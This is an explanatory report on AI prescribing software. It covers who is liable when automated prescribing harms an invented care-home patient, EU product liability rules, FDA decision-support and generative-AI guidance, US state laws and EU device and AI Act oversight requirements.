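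Managing heart failure means changing doses, which Utah forbids Doctronic's software to do. Letting software change them could be worth attempting because some changes can't wait three months. For example, the invented patient may need more furosemide if she gains two kilograms of fluid in three days, and less or none if she has diarrhoea.

The task is similar to using the insulin formula described earlier, but harder. Daily weight and blood pressure are easy to collect in a care home, while potassium and kidney function normally require a blood sample. One change can also have several effects. More furosemide may clear her lungs, lower her blood pressure and damage her kidneys in the same week. An agent given only her weight could keep raising the dose while her kidneys failed. It would need recent blood results before each increase, a firm maximum dose, and a nurse or doctor who could respond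 the same day when it escalated a problem.

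## Who is answerable for a harmful change

Suppose software orders lorazepam for the invented patient, no clinician checks the order, and care-home staff give her a tablet at ten each evening. On the third night she gets up to use the toilet, falls and breaks her hip. She could claim against several people and organisations, and each of them could plausibly blame another.

No current service could lawfully issue that order. Utah's pilots exclude controlled substances, and in England only a qualified person can prescribe. If software did issue it, either the software would have exceeded its permission or the law would have changed to allow it. Courts have barely dealt with either situation. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind the AI has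 the prescriber's usual responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The ordinary rules on careless professionals and faulty products still give some idea of how the patient's claim would go.

### What she would have to prove

Most claims against clinicians are for *negligence*. The patient must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard the law expects, and so caused her injury. In England, clinicians usually meet that standard if they acted as a responsible body of their colleagues would, provided that the colleagues' view has a logical basis. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is also liable for the negligence of its staff at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This matters because care workers, unlike care homes, usually have no insurance.

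Under *product liability*, the patient must prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. In Europe, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Both routes require proof of causation, and this may be her biggest problem because she might have fallen anyway. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 similar residents break a hip in a given month without lorazepam, and 3 in 1,000 do so with it. (These figures are invented.) The drug then accounts for one in three of the fractures among those who take it:

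share due to the drug = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 33%

A civil court decides on what is more likely than not, so she would lose on these figures alone. The share of cases attributable to the drug exceeds 50% only if the drug more than doubles the risk. Evidence about the night itself could change the result. For example, a note made at midnight that she drifted off mid-sentence, when she had been alert the evening before, would be stronger evidence than any population average.

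### The developer

A negligence claim against the developer would focus on design and testing. The rule against starting a benzodiazepine with an opioid is old, well known and easy to program, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving it out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that Doctronic's service has hard stops against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. If a service with such a stop issued lorazepam anyway, it would clearly have malfunctioned.

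The same office mentions an outside security test that found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely, but a claimant could use such a test report to show that a developer knew about a weakness before it hurt anyone.

A defect is much harder to prove when the software makes a poor judgement instead of breaking a fixed limit. No prescriber is always right, so one bad order doesn't prove a defect. The patient's expert might have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as the same software with an interaction check, would have made the mistake less often. The expert would also need to know what the software did on the night. Repeated runs in the NHS test showed that language models can give different answers to the same record, so one sensible answer on a rerun wouldn't clear the developer. The developer may also have replaced the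 model by then.

The developer's most likely defence is that somebody else supplied bad information. If the care home's list omitted oxycodone, the software could not have detected an interaction with it. The developer might also argue that a professional should have caught the error. American drug and device makers can often argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, who then had to protect the patient. That argument is weak for a service sold on the basis that no doctor needs to look. Advertising could weaken it further, because a company that compares its software to a doctor may encourage a court to do the same. Doctronic describes itself as "the world's #1 AI doctor", according to *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026), published in Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen.

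Deliberate wrongdoing is easier to condemn, but it may be no easier for a patient to discover. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) examines a vendor that secretly biased its decision support from 2016 to spring 2019 to promote long-acting opioids. Doctors who used it prescribed more opioids than a comparison group and remained more likely to prescribe them after the vendor removed the function. The details match Practice Fusion, a health records company that agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to settle American criminal and civil investigations. A patient harmed by one of those prescriptions would have had little chance of finding the cause alone.

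### Europe's new rules on defective software

It is often unclear whether software counts as a product. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that a customer downloads or uses online. American courts have often treated software as a service, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed.

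The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A substantial update can count as a new product, so software launched before that date can still come under the new directive. Free, open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers supply it non-commercially, but a company that builds a commercial prescribing service on it can still be liable.

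The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. But the directive makes each easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- **Obvious malfunctions.** The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
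- **Technical complexity.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
- **Updates.** A developer normally escapes liability if the defect arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, that the developer controlled.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. It can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability.

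These rules would help the patient most in proving that the software was defective. A court could order the developer to produce the record of that night, and the missing opioid check would be strong evidence. Proving that lorazepam caused the fall would still be difficult. A court can presume causation when the injury is typical of the defect, and a fall is typical of oversedation. But the developer would reply that frail people with dementia often fall.

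Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they often miss such deadlines. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. A directive doesn't by itself bind private companies, so judges in a country without the new law would have to interpret the old one as generously as its wording allows. A patient who still lost might have to claim against the state for the delay. The directive doesn't apply in England, so a resident there would have to rely on negligence or try a claim under the 1987 Act.

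### The doctor whose name is on the order

Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, a Utah patient is the patient of the named supervising doctor, and each renewal is the practice of medicine by that doctor, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". She therefore wouldn't need to argue about whether the doctor owed her a duty of care, but she would still have to prove that the doctor did something wrong. A doctor who never saw the order didn't misjudge it, so the patient would do better to argue that no careful doctor would agree to be the named doctor for a system that could sedate a frail woman unchecked. She could also argue that the doctor approved poor rules or ignored earlier warnings.

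The likely defence is that the doctor followed a plan the state had approved. That would be reasonable for a renewal of ramipril but would fail for lorazepam, which the plan forbids.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor doesn't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. A doctor who rang a care home to ask whether a resident was drowsy could lose this protection. A careful doctor probably has little to fear from the division anyway, but the wording gives doctors a reason to avoid such contact.

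### The care home and the pharmacist

The care home would face two kinds of claim. The first is vicarious liability for its staff. The patient would have to prove that a reasonably careful worker would have held back the third tablet, or checked on her at midnight, because she had been hard to rouse that morning. The second is the home's own negligence in choosing the software, training people to use it or staffing the night shift. In the United States, she could also cite the federal rules on unnecessary drugs and chemical restraints. Proving a breach of those rules doesn't automatically win a private claim, but it would help show that care was poor.

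The home would reply that its workers followed what looked like a valid order, and that choosing the treatment isn't their job. That is a fair defence for the first dose, but it weakens each night that staff see her sedated and do nothing. If the worker came from an agency, the home and the agency might also dispute which of them was responsible.

The pharmacist has less of an excuse for missing the interaction. If the same pharmacy supplied the oxycodone, a reasonable pharmacist would have noticed the combination and called someone. A pharmacist who had no record of the opioid could defend the claim more easily. A heavy workload could also be part of the defence, but it rarely fully excuses missing a danger that every pharmacist learns about.

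The pharmacist must also ask whether the prescription is valid. Worst Pills, Best Pills explains that under US federal law, a prescription drug counts as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and that selling a misbranded drug is a crime. It is unclear whether software can be a "practitioner". Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Doctronic's use of a named doctor may partly be a response to that problem.

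### A clinician who ignored or followed an alert

Suppose a GP saw the proposal and an alert about oxycodone, but overrode the alert. The patient would have to show that no responsible GP would have done the same. The GP might reply that clinicians override about four in five interaction alerts. That would explain the mistake but not excuse it, because a common practice still has to be logical, and this alert concerns one of the most dangerous combinations on her list. A recorded reason such as "Dying, distressed, family informed" would help the GP much more, and could justify the order. Recording "will monitor" would make matters worse if nobody monitored her.

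A GP who followed bad advice isn't automatically protected from liability either. If the software recommended lorazepam and showed no alert, the GP would argue that relying on approved software was reasonable. The patient would reply that oxycodone was on the same screen and that the GP signed after four seconds. The General Medical Council requires doctors to be satisfied that a medicine suits the patient, whoever proposes it. The GP could try to recover part of the damages from the developer, but would need much the same evidence of a defect as the patient would.

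An override leaves a record with the GP's name on it, but stopping a good treatment because of an alert often leaves none. GPs who fear a legal claim may therefore follow alerts they should override. A court could reduce that pressure by giving real weight to a sensible reason the GP wrote down at the time.

### The state that waived its rules

A claim against Utah would probably fail. The patient would have to prove that officials owed her a duty and approved the service carelessly, and overcome the state's immunity. *The Law of Medical Malpractice in Utah*, a law firm's guide, lists sovereign immunity among the limits on liability. Utah's immunity statute specifically protects decisions to grant or refuse licences and similar approvals. Doctronic has agreed to cover the cost of claims against the two state offices that arise from its work under the agreement.

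Under the waiver, the state gave up some of its power to punish the company and its doctors, as long as they keep to the agreement, but patients can still sue. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability". An order for lorazepam would fall outside the agreement, so officials could also take action over it.

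### What the patient accepts by clicking "I agree"

Two articles in medical journals argue that Doctronic's patients would struggle to hold anyone to account. Jaiswal and colleagues published *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, they argue that after an ordinary mistake, the patient can turn to one named clinician with a licence, a board and an insurer. With automated renewal in Utah, they argue, responsibility is spread over five parties: the developer, the pharmacy, the state agency, the patient who accepted the terms of service, and a contracted doctor who had checked only earlier requests. They report that the terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the court.

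Mello (2026) raised a similar concern in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in JAMA Health Forum in March. She thinks the pilot has meaningful safeguards and deserves serious consideration, but she objects that the terms disclaim liability and that there is no plan for independent evaluation. The state has since brought in outside evaluators for its health care pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

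Doctronic's current, undated terms are better for Utah patients than these criticisms suggest. The table compares them with the *Terms of Service* (2024), which predate the pilot.

| | 2024 terms | Current terms: free chatbot | Current terms: Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient relationship | No | No | Yes, with the named doctor |
| Most the company will pay | $1 or three months' fees, whichever is more | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is more | The limits of its insurance |
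| Where most disputes go | Delaware courts | Arbitration | Arbitration |

The critics may have read an earlier version or applied the chatbot's clauses to the renewal service, but their point about arbitration still holds. A patient can opt out only by posting a letter to San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. The terms also ban class actions, so patients harmed by the same fault couldn't sue together.

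Injured patients can sue the company, contrary to the critics' charge that nobody can be sued. The state's agreement leaves them free to seek any legally available remedy from Doctronic, which told Marketplace that it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. This doesn't show that a patient would receive enough money. The terms don't specify the insurance limits, and the agreement requires adequate "financial resources" but sets no minimum cover.

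Software can also repeat a mistake across many patients. If the insurance limit were $1 million in total and one faulty update injured 20 people, they could receive an average of only $50,000 each. A regulator should require a minimum amount of cover per patient and publish that amount. Doctors also need to check their own policies, as JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* advises, because the malpractice rules for AI decisions are still unsettled.

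The invented patient may not be bound by the terms. If her daughter held the phone and tapped "I agree" without legal authority to act for her, a court might decide that she never accepted arbitration. But her lawyer would have to argue that point before anyone discussed the fall, and that costs money. Utah also sends malpractice claims to a review panel before a lawsuit unless both sides agree to skip it, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the state law, *78B 3 416*. Because she is 84 and has no earnings to lose, her damages may be too small to attract a lawyer to a technically difficult case.

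### Is the reviewer there to check or to take the blame?

Critics argue that a doctor named on every order is there to absorb the blame, even though the arrangement looks like a safeguard. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash.

Blaming the doctor is unfair when the doctor can't realistically check the software's work. Suppose one doctor is the named prescriber for 2,000 renewals a month. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 167 hours, roughly a full working month, so a doctor who also sees patients would have to sign most of them unread. Experiments on automation bias make the blame even harder to defend, because people often miss an error when the software gives no warning. Punishing an individual for such a predictable failure does little to prevent the next one, and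 it may spare the company that set the workload from blame.

Yet having no named clinician could be worse. Barber and colleagues concluded that nobody was responsible for the whole system in English care homes. When five parties are involved and none is in charge, each can assume that another is watching. A named clinician gives the family someone to ring and pharmacists someone to warn. That person also has a professional reason to stop the service when several residents become drowsy in the same week.

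The sensible compromise is to name one clinician and make that person answerable only for what they control. They would answer for the list of permitted drugs, the escalation rules, the samples they review and the decision to suspend the service. They would need paid time, access to every complaint and the power to switch the software off without the company's permission. The company would answer for individual orders that nobody reviewed, and its insurance would also cover the clinician. Checking 10% of 2,000 renewals would take about 17 hours a month, which one person can do properly.

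A clinician who reviews a particular order should answer for that review, provided they had the information and time to refuse the order. A signature alone doesn't show that they had either.

### The records that would settle the argument

Almost every dispute in this case depends on what the software had in front of it and what people saw. Public Citizen warned Utah in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that disciplinary review suffers badly without reliable audit trails and preserved decision logs. An investigator would need at least these records:

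| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and date | Whether the software knew about oxycodone, dementia and her kidney function |
| Versions of the software, its instructions and its drug database | Whether an expert is testing the same system |
| The full output, including rejected alternatives | Whether it considered stopping oxybutynin |
| Alerts shown, hidden or overridden, with reasons | Who had a warning, and what they did about it |
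| The reviewer's name, what they opened and for how long, or a plain entry of "none" | Whether anyone really checked the order |
| Times of the proposal, order, supply and each dose | Who could still have stopped it |
| Observations after each dose | Whether she was sedated before she fell |

The log must contain a copy of the inputs made at the time. If it only links to the patient's current record, a correction made after the fall could make it look as if oxycodone had been among the inputs all along. The developer should also keep the old model working, because a version number is of little use if nobody can run that version. Even with the old model available, an expert should run the case many times and report how often lorazepam appears.

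In its proposal, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review. But the agreement exempts its software from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The agreement leaves privacy law intact, so the patient may still have a right to a copy of whatever the company holds. Sending the full record of each decision to her GP and care home when the software issues the order would be simpler. It would also prevent the company from altering the only copy.

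These records need to be kept for a long time. The EU directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and up to 25 for some injuries that are slow to appear. In England, an adult usually has three years to claim for an injury, but that period doesn't run while the claimant lacks the mental capacity to conduct a case. A woman with dementia may never regain that capacity, so her family could bring a claim much later. If the developer deleted its logs after three years, they could be gone by then.

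## How regulators treat prescribing software

Regulators decide what a company must show before its software reaches a patient. In the United States, federal regulators require no such evidence for much prescribing software. American law depends heavily on whether a health professional stands between the software and the patient and can check the software's reasoning. European law puts more weight on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. As a result, the same drug interaction alert can count as a medical device in France but not in the United States.

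### The four American criteria

In US law a medical device is, roughly, a product other than a drug that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software can be one. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the definition, but only if it meets all four criteria explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a test or monitoring device.
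2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The line between the first two criteria depends on how often a value is measured. A single potassium result is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. Blood pressure readings from separate appointments generally aren't a pattern.

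Whether software meets the third criterion depends on who reads its advice. A nurse or pharmacist counts as a health professional, but the hypothetical patient's daughter doesn't. Software that gives advice about lorazepam could therefore fall under device law when the daughter uses it, but not when a nurse does.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. The software should also show what information is missing for the patient, such as a recent kidney test. One of the FDA's examples fails only this criterion. The software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't give the doctor the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

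A weakness of this criterion is that it concerns what the software is intended to let people do, and people often don't do what they can, as Lyell and colleagues' experiment on automation bias showed. The FDA accepts that some developers may need to test how people use their product. But at a March town hall, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency has no specific recommendations for such testing.

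### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and the four criteria didn't change because they are in the statute.

The larger change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed the third criterion, so developers seemed to need to list several options even when only one made sense, according to the law firm Covington. The FDA still thinks this software fails the criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy, called *enforcement discretion*, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules without asking Congress.

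One of the new examples is software for patients similar to the invented one. It drafts a treatment plan, possibly including medicines, for someone with cognitive impairment, using the diagnosis, other conditions, age, sex and the patient's preferences. A health professional must review, revise and finalise the plan. The listed inputs don't include current medicines, so the example would be a poor specification for a developer to copy. Without the invented patient's medicine list, the software couldn't identify oxybutynin as a possible cause of her confusion.

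Covington and an article in the National Law Review both point out that nobody has defined when only one option is "clinically appropriate". This matters because the developer makes the first judgement about its own product, usually without asking the FDA.

Commentators disagreed about the other change, which concerns urgent decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reported that the FDA had removed its discussion of urgency and automation, and so widened the range of unregulated software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) interpreted urgency as now falling under more than one criterion. Covington thought the FDA had moved the restriction but kept its overall approach.

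Covington was right about the guidance, which now states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The level of automation also counts under that criterion. The FDA caused part of the confusion by leaving some wording about urgency under the third criterion on 6 January. It deleted that wording on 29 January, and at the town hall, officials confirmed that urgency now counts only under the fourth.

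Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so moving urgency from the third criterion to the fourth hardly changes what counts as one. The move does affect the new leniency for single recommendations, which applies only when software fails the third criterion alone. Software that gives a single urgent recommendation also fails the fourth, so the leniency doesn't cover it.

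What counts as urgent is still unclear. The guidance treats a prediction of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as too urgent, but an official said at the town hall that not every 24-hour prediction is. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* complained that nobody can tell what period would be acceptable. For the invented patient, a proposal for regular lorazepam after three bad nights can wait until a doctor has examined her, but a request at three in the morning, when she is hitting out at staff, probably can't. The same program could receive both, so the developer would need to state which it is for.

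### Four products under the criteria

No regulator has ruled on these four products, but the guidance makes the likely answers fairly clear.

| Product | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alert shown to a prescriber | Not a device | The FDA gives such alerts as an example, if the prescriber can check the basis |
| Sedation score calculated from the medicine list | At most a device that the FDA leaves alone | A single score is tolerated where one score is clinically appropriate |
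| Language model that proposes only lorazepam to a doctor | Device, with enforcement | Other options are appropriate, so a single directive fails the third criterion |
| Software that orders lorazepam alone | Device, with enforcement | No professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis |

The FDA's examples of interaction alerts include drugs that conflict with each other, with an allergy or with a disease. The agency advises developers to link each alert to a current source, such as the official drug label. Its guidance doesn't cover hard stops, which are alerts that nobody can override. These would be harder to fit within the guidance because they direct the prescriber instead of informing them.

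Regulators treat the sedation score lightly because it uses a list of drugs and doses, and because the doctor has time to think about it. In contrast, the FDA classifies software as a device, for several reasons, if it analyses hourly oxygen and pulse readings and warns of deterioration. This stricter treatment is defensible, since an alarm that fails silently is worse than no alarm if staff have stopped checking. But a care home can therefore more easily buy a score calculated before the first tablet than a tool that might detect a patient's breathing slowing down afterwards.

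How the law treats the language model depends on the model's design. If it gave the doctor a list of options (stop oxybutynin, look for constipation and infection, wait two days, or try lorazepam) with the evidence for each, it would probably meet the third criterion. This would also be a better product, so here the law favors the better design. An FDA official confirmed at the town hall that a language model can also meet the fourth criterion if it lets the professional review the basis for its advice.

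A model's explanation isn't necessarily the cause of its answer, which makes the answer difficult to review. In Hou and colleagues' tests, models that wrongly kept a warning usually mentioned the fact that made it unnecessary, so a doctor reviewing the explanation would find it well informed. Facts from the record, with their dates, and the relevant guideline are a safer basis for review than the model's account of its reasoning.

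Software that prescribes without a clinician falls well outside the exclusion from medical device regulation, but the FDA hasn't said how it would regulate such software. The law firm Covington noted that the FDA's January guidance doesn't address AI-generated prescription renewals. Utah's waiver doesn't determine how the FDA would treat them, because a state can suspend only its own rules.

### A driving test for generative AI

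On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA asks 26 questions in it, and says that the paper isn't guidance, changes no policy, and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. After a similar paper in 2019, the FDA took years to issue the main guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

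The paper sorts software by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale runs from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. Prescribing counts as acting, but the risk varies. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the FDA's comparison, in which prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Software that prescribed lorazepam to a frail woman on oxycodone, with no doctor involved, would be near the top of both scales.

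According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a product's advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". For example, "Many residents in her position take 0.5 mg of lorazepam at ten" would still steer the reader towards lorazepam.

The most discussed idea is to test software roughly as medicine tests doctors, with an examination followed by supervised practice. The examination would consist of standard tests of the finished product, not of the language model inside it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas that the tests might cover. Several match problems that have already appeared in prescribing software:

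| Area of the test | Why it matters for the invented patient |
|---|---|
| Contraindications, interactions and special populations | She takes an opioid and has dementia |
| Doses adjusted for weight and kidney function | Her eGFR is 35 |
| Follow-up questions and premature conclusions | Nobody has asked about her bowels |
| Repeated runs and rephrased questions | A second run might give different advice |
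| False confidence, and when to defer to a clinician | Her record is incomplete |
| Escalating too little or too much | Sending everyone to hospital also does harm |

The second stage, which the FDA calls *clinical confirmation*, would test the software in realistic use. The developer might run it on old records, run it in the background with its answers hidden from staff, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. Riskier products might need a trial. This stage is essential for prescribing because most of the failures in the NHS test came from misjudging the patient's situation, not from gaps in textbook knowledge.

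The law firm Wilson Sonsini highlights two more questions in the paper. The FDA asks whether it should sometimes test the clinician and the software together, which would measure automation bias directly. It also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which may be no care at all. That comparison would help a company that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets for people who have no doctor, but it would do little for one that prescribes sedatives to care home residents, because a GP could examine them instead.

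The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The developer would repeat the tests on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changed. Independent clinicians would review samples of real cases, and the product's performance would be monitored for gradual decline.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) questions how new the two stages are. She points out that they amount to the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Her more basic objection is that the paper proposing them doesn't explain how a developer should specify what a generative product is supposed to do, and without that nobody can set a pass mark. This gap is serious in prescribing because, before testing whether software handles agitation correctly, someone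 has to decide whether the right answer for the invented patient is a drug, an examination or a laxative.

The FDA may already have set a precedent for clearing a narrow product. Innolitics reports that the agency cleared UpDoc in December 2025, and describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. MedTech Dive, however, reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be true if UpDoc isn't yet on sale, or if the reporter didn't count a product whose decisions come from fixed rules. The design makes sense for a task such as applying an insulin formula, because the language model can ask how the patient is eating but can't make up a dose.

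### What doctors and companies want

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and device companies. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. One resolution put to that meeting went further and asked the AMA to write model state laws against replacing doctors with AI in prescribing and against licensing AI "providers". The AMA has also asked Congress to restrict chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness and to require FDA review when their output works as clinical care, according to Medical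 Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026).

Doctors know what can go wrong with a prescription, but they also have an interest in remaining the only people who can write one. The objection to letting software prescribe sedatives unchecked is strong on its merits. A blanket ban on substituting software for a doctor is harder to justify when a stable patient with recent blood tests has run out of ramipril on a Sunday.

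Companies also have an interest in how their devices are regulated. Innolitics, which helps device makers get FDA clearance, argues for fewer studies before sale and more monitoring afterwards. It says a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. But RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reported that, in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring these devices, industry groups considered existing controls sufficient. MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting while companies opposed new requirements. Although these positions come from different organisations, patients would have neither safeguard if regulators relaxed the checks before sale and companies then resisted the checks after it.

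### Devices are federal, doctors are state

Both federal and state law apply to prescribing software. Congress regulates products sold across state lines, so the FDA oversees drugs and devices. The states license professions, so each state decides who may practise medicine and prescribe. When federal law requires a prescription, it must come from a practitioner licensed under state law.

This division between regulating devices and regulating medical practice worked well enough while devices were tools that doctors used. Software that chooses and orders a drug is a product that also does a doctor's job. RAPS reported that some FDA advisers questioned at a 2024 meeting whether the agency should be involved in generative AI at all, since it doesn't regulate medical practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes similar doubts among lawyers about devices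 that can perform a doctor's duties. A test modelled on medical licensing strengthens those doubts, because states are responsible for licensing doctors.

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill wouldn't by itself allow any software to prescribe, but it would remove the doubt about whether a pharmacy can lawfully fill a prescription that only software has issued. Its requirement for FDA review is stricter than anything in Utah's arrangement with Doctronic, though the bill doesn't specify how well the software must perform.

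Software probably still couldn't prescribe lorazepam under the bill, because a separate federal law, which the bill doesn't amend, requires anyone who prescribes a controlled substance to be registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Most states' licensing laws already let only licensed people prescribe, so these states don't need a separate ban on AI prescribing. Their newer laws mostly deal with related problems.

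| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Utah | Lets officials waive state rules for a particular company's trial |
| Texas | Lets clinicians use AI to suggest a diagnosis or treatment, but they must review the records it creates and tell the patient (since September 2025) |
| Illinois | Bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy, and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan it drafts (since August 2025) |
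| California | Bars AI from implying that its advice comes from a licensed professional (since January 2026) |

The Texas law most closely matches the degrees of automation in which a clinician stays involved. The Illinois law has the clearest ban, but the ban covers talking therapy, so it wouldn't stop software from renewing a prescription for oxybutynin.

### The rule against age discrimination

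A 2024 federal rule bars health care organisations that take federal money from using *patient care decision support tools* to discriminate by age, race, colour, national origin, sex or disability. Since May 2025 these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

The rule still appears to apply to age. In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but the decision did not remove the rule's duty concerning age.

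The rule allows software to use age. The Beers criteria start at 65 for good medical reasons, and software that ignored the patient's age would be more dangerous. The concern is a tool that treats age as a reason to do less. For example, a model trained on past prescribing might learn that doctors seldom investigate agitation in women over 80 and often sedate them, and then recommend the same. A nursing home that takes Medicare or Medicaid payments would have to look for this, which may be hard because the developer holds the training data. The home could at least run the same case with the age changed from 84 to 54 and compare whether the software recommends an examination at each age.

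### Europe sorts software by possible harm

In 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act directly on the patient's body. The case was brought by Philips and the French industry association Snitem. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose recommendations a doctor can check.

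Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation then sets the class of any software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

| What the decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

An independent organisation called a *notified body* must assess products in class IIa or above before sale. Software outside these descriptions falls in class I, and its manufacturer certifies it. A literal reading of Rule 11 could put almost any interaction checker in class III, because a bad drug combination can kill. Official EU guidance is milder and puts software that only informs a doctor's decision in class IIa. Software that ordered lorazepam for someone on oxycodone would be unlikely to qualify for that lower class.

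Many older products have not yet undergone this assessment. Programs that their makers certified as class I under the previous rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to loosen Rule 11, so some of these programs may never need the full assessment.

The AI Act adds a second layer of regulation. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. That would include most language models that propose medicines. A plain table of interacting drug pairs probably isn't AI under the Act, because people wrote all its rules.

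Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care home couldn't meet this requirement by naming an agency worker who has no authority to withhold a tablet.

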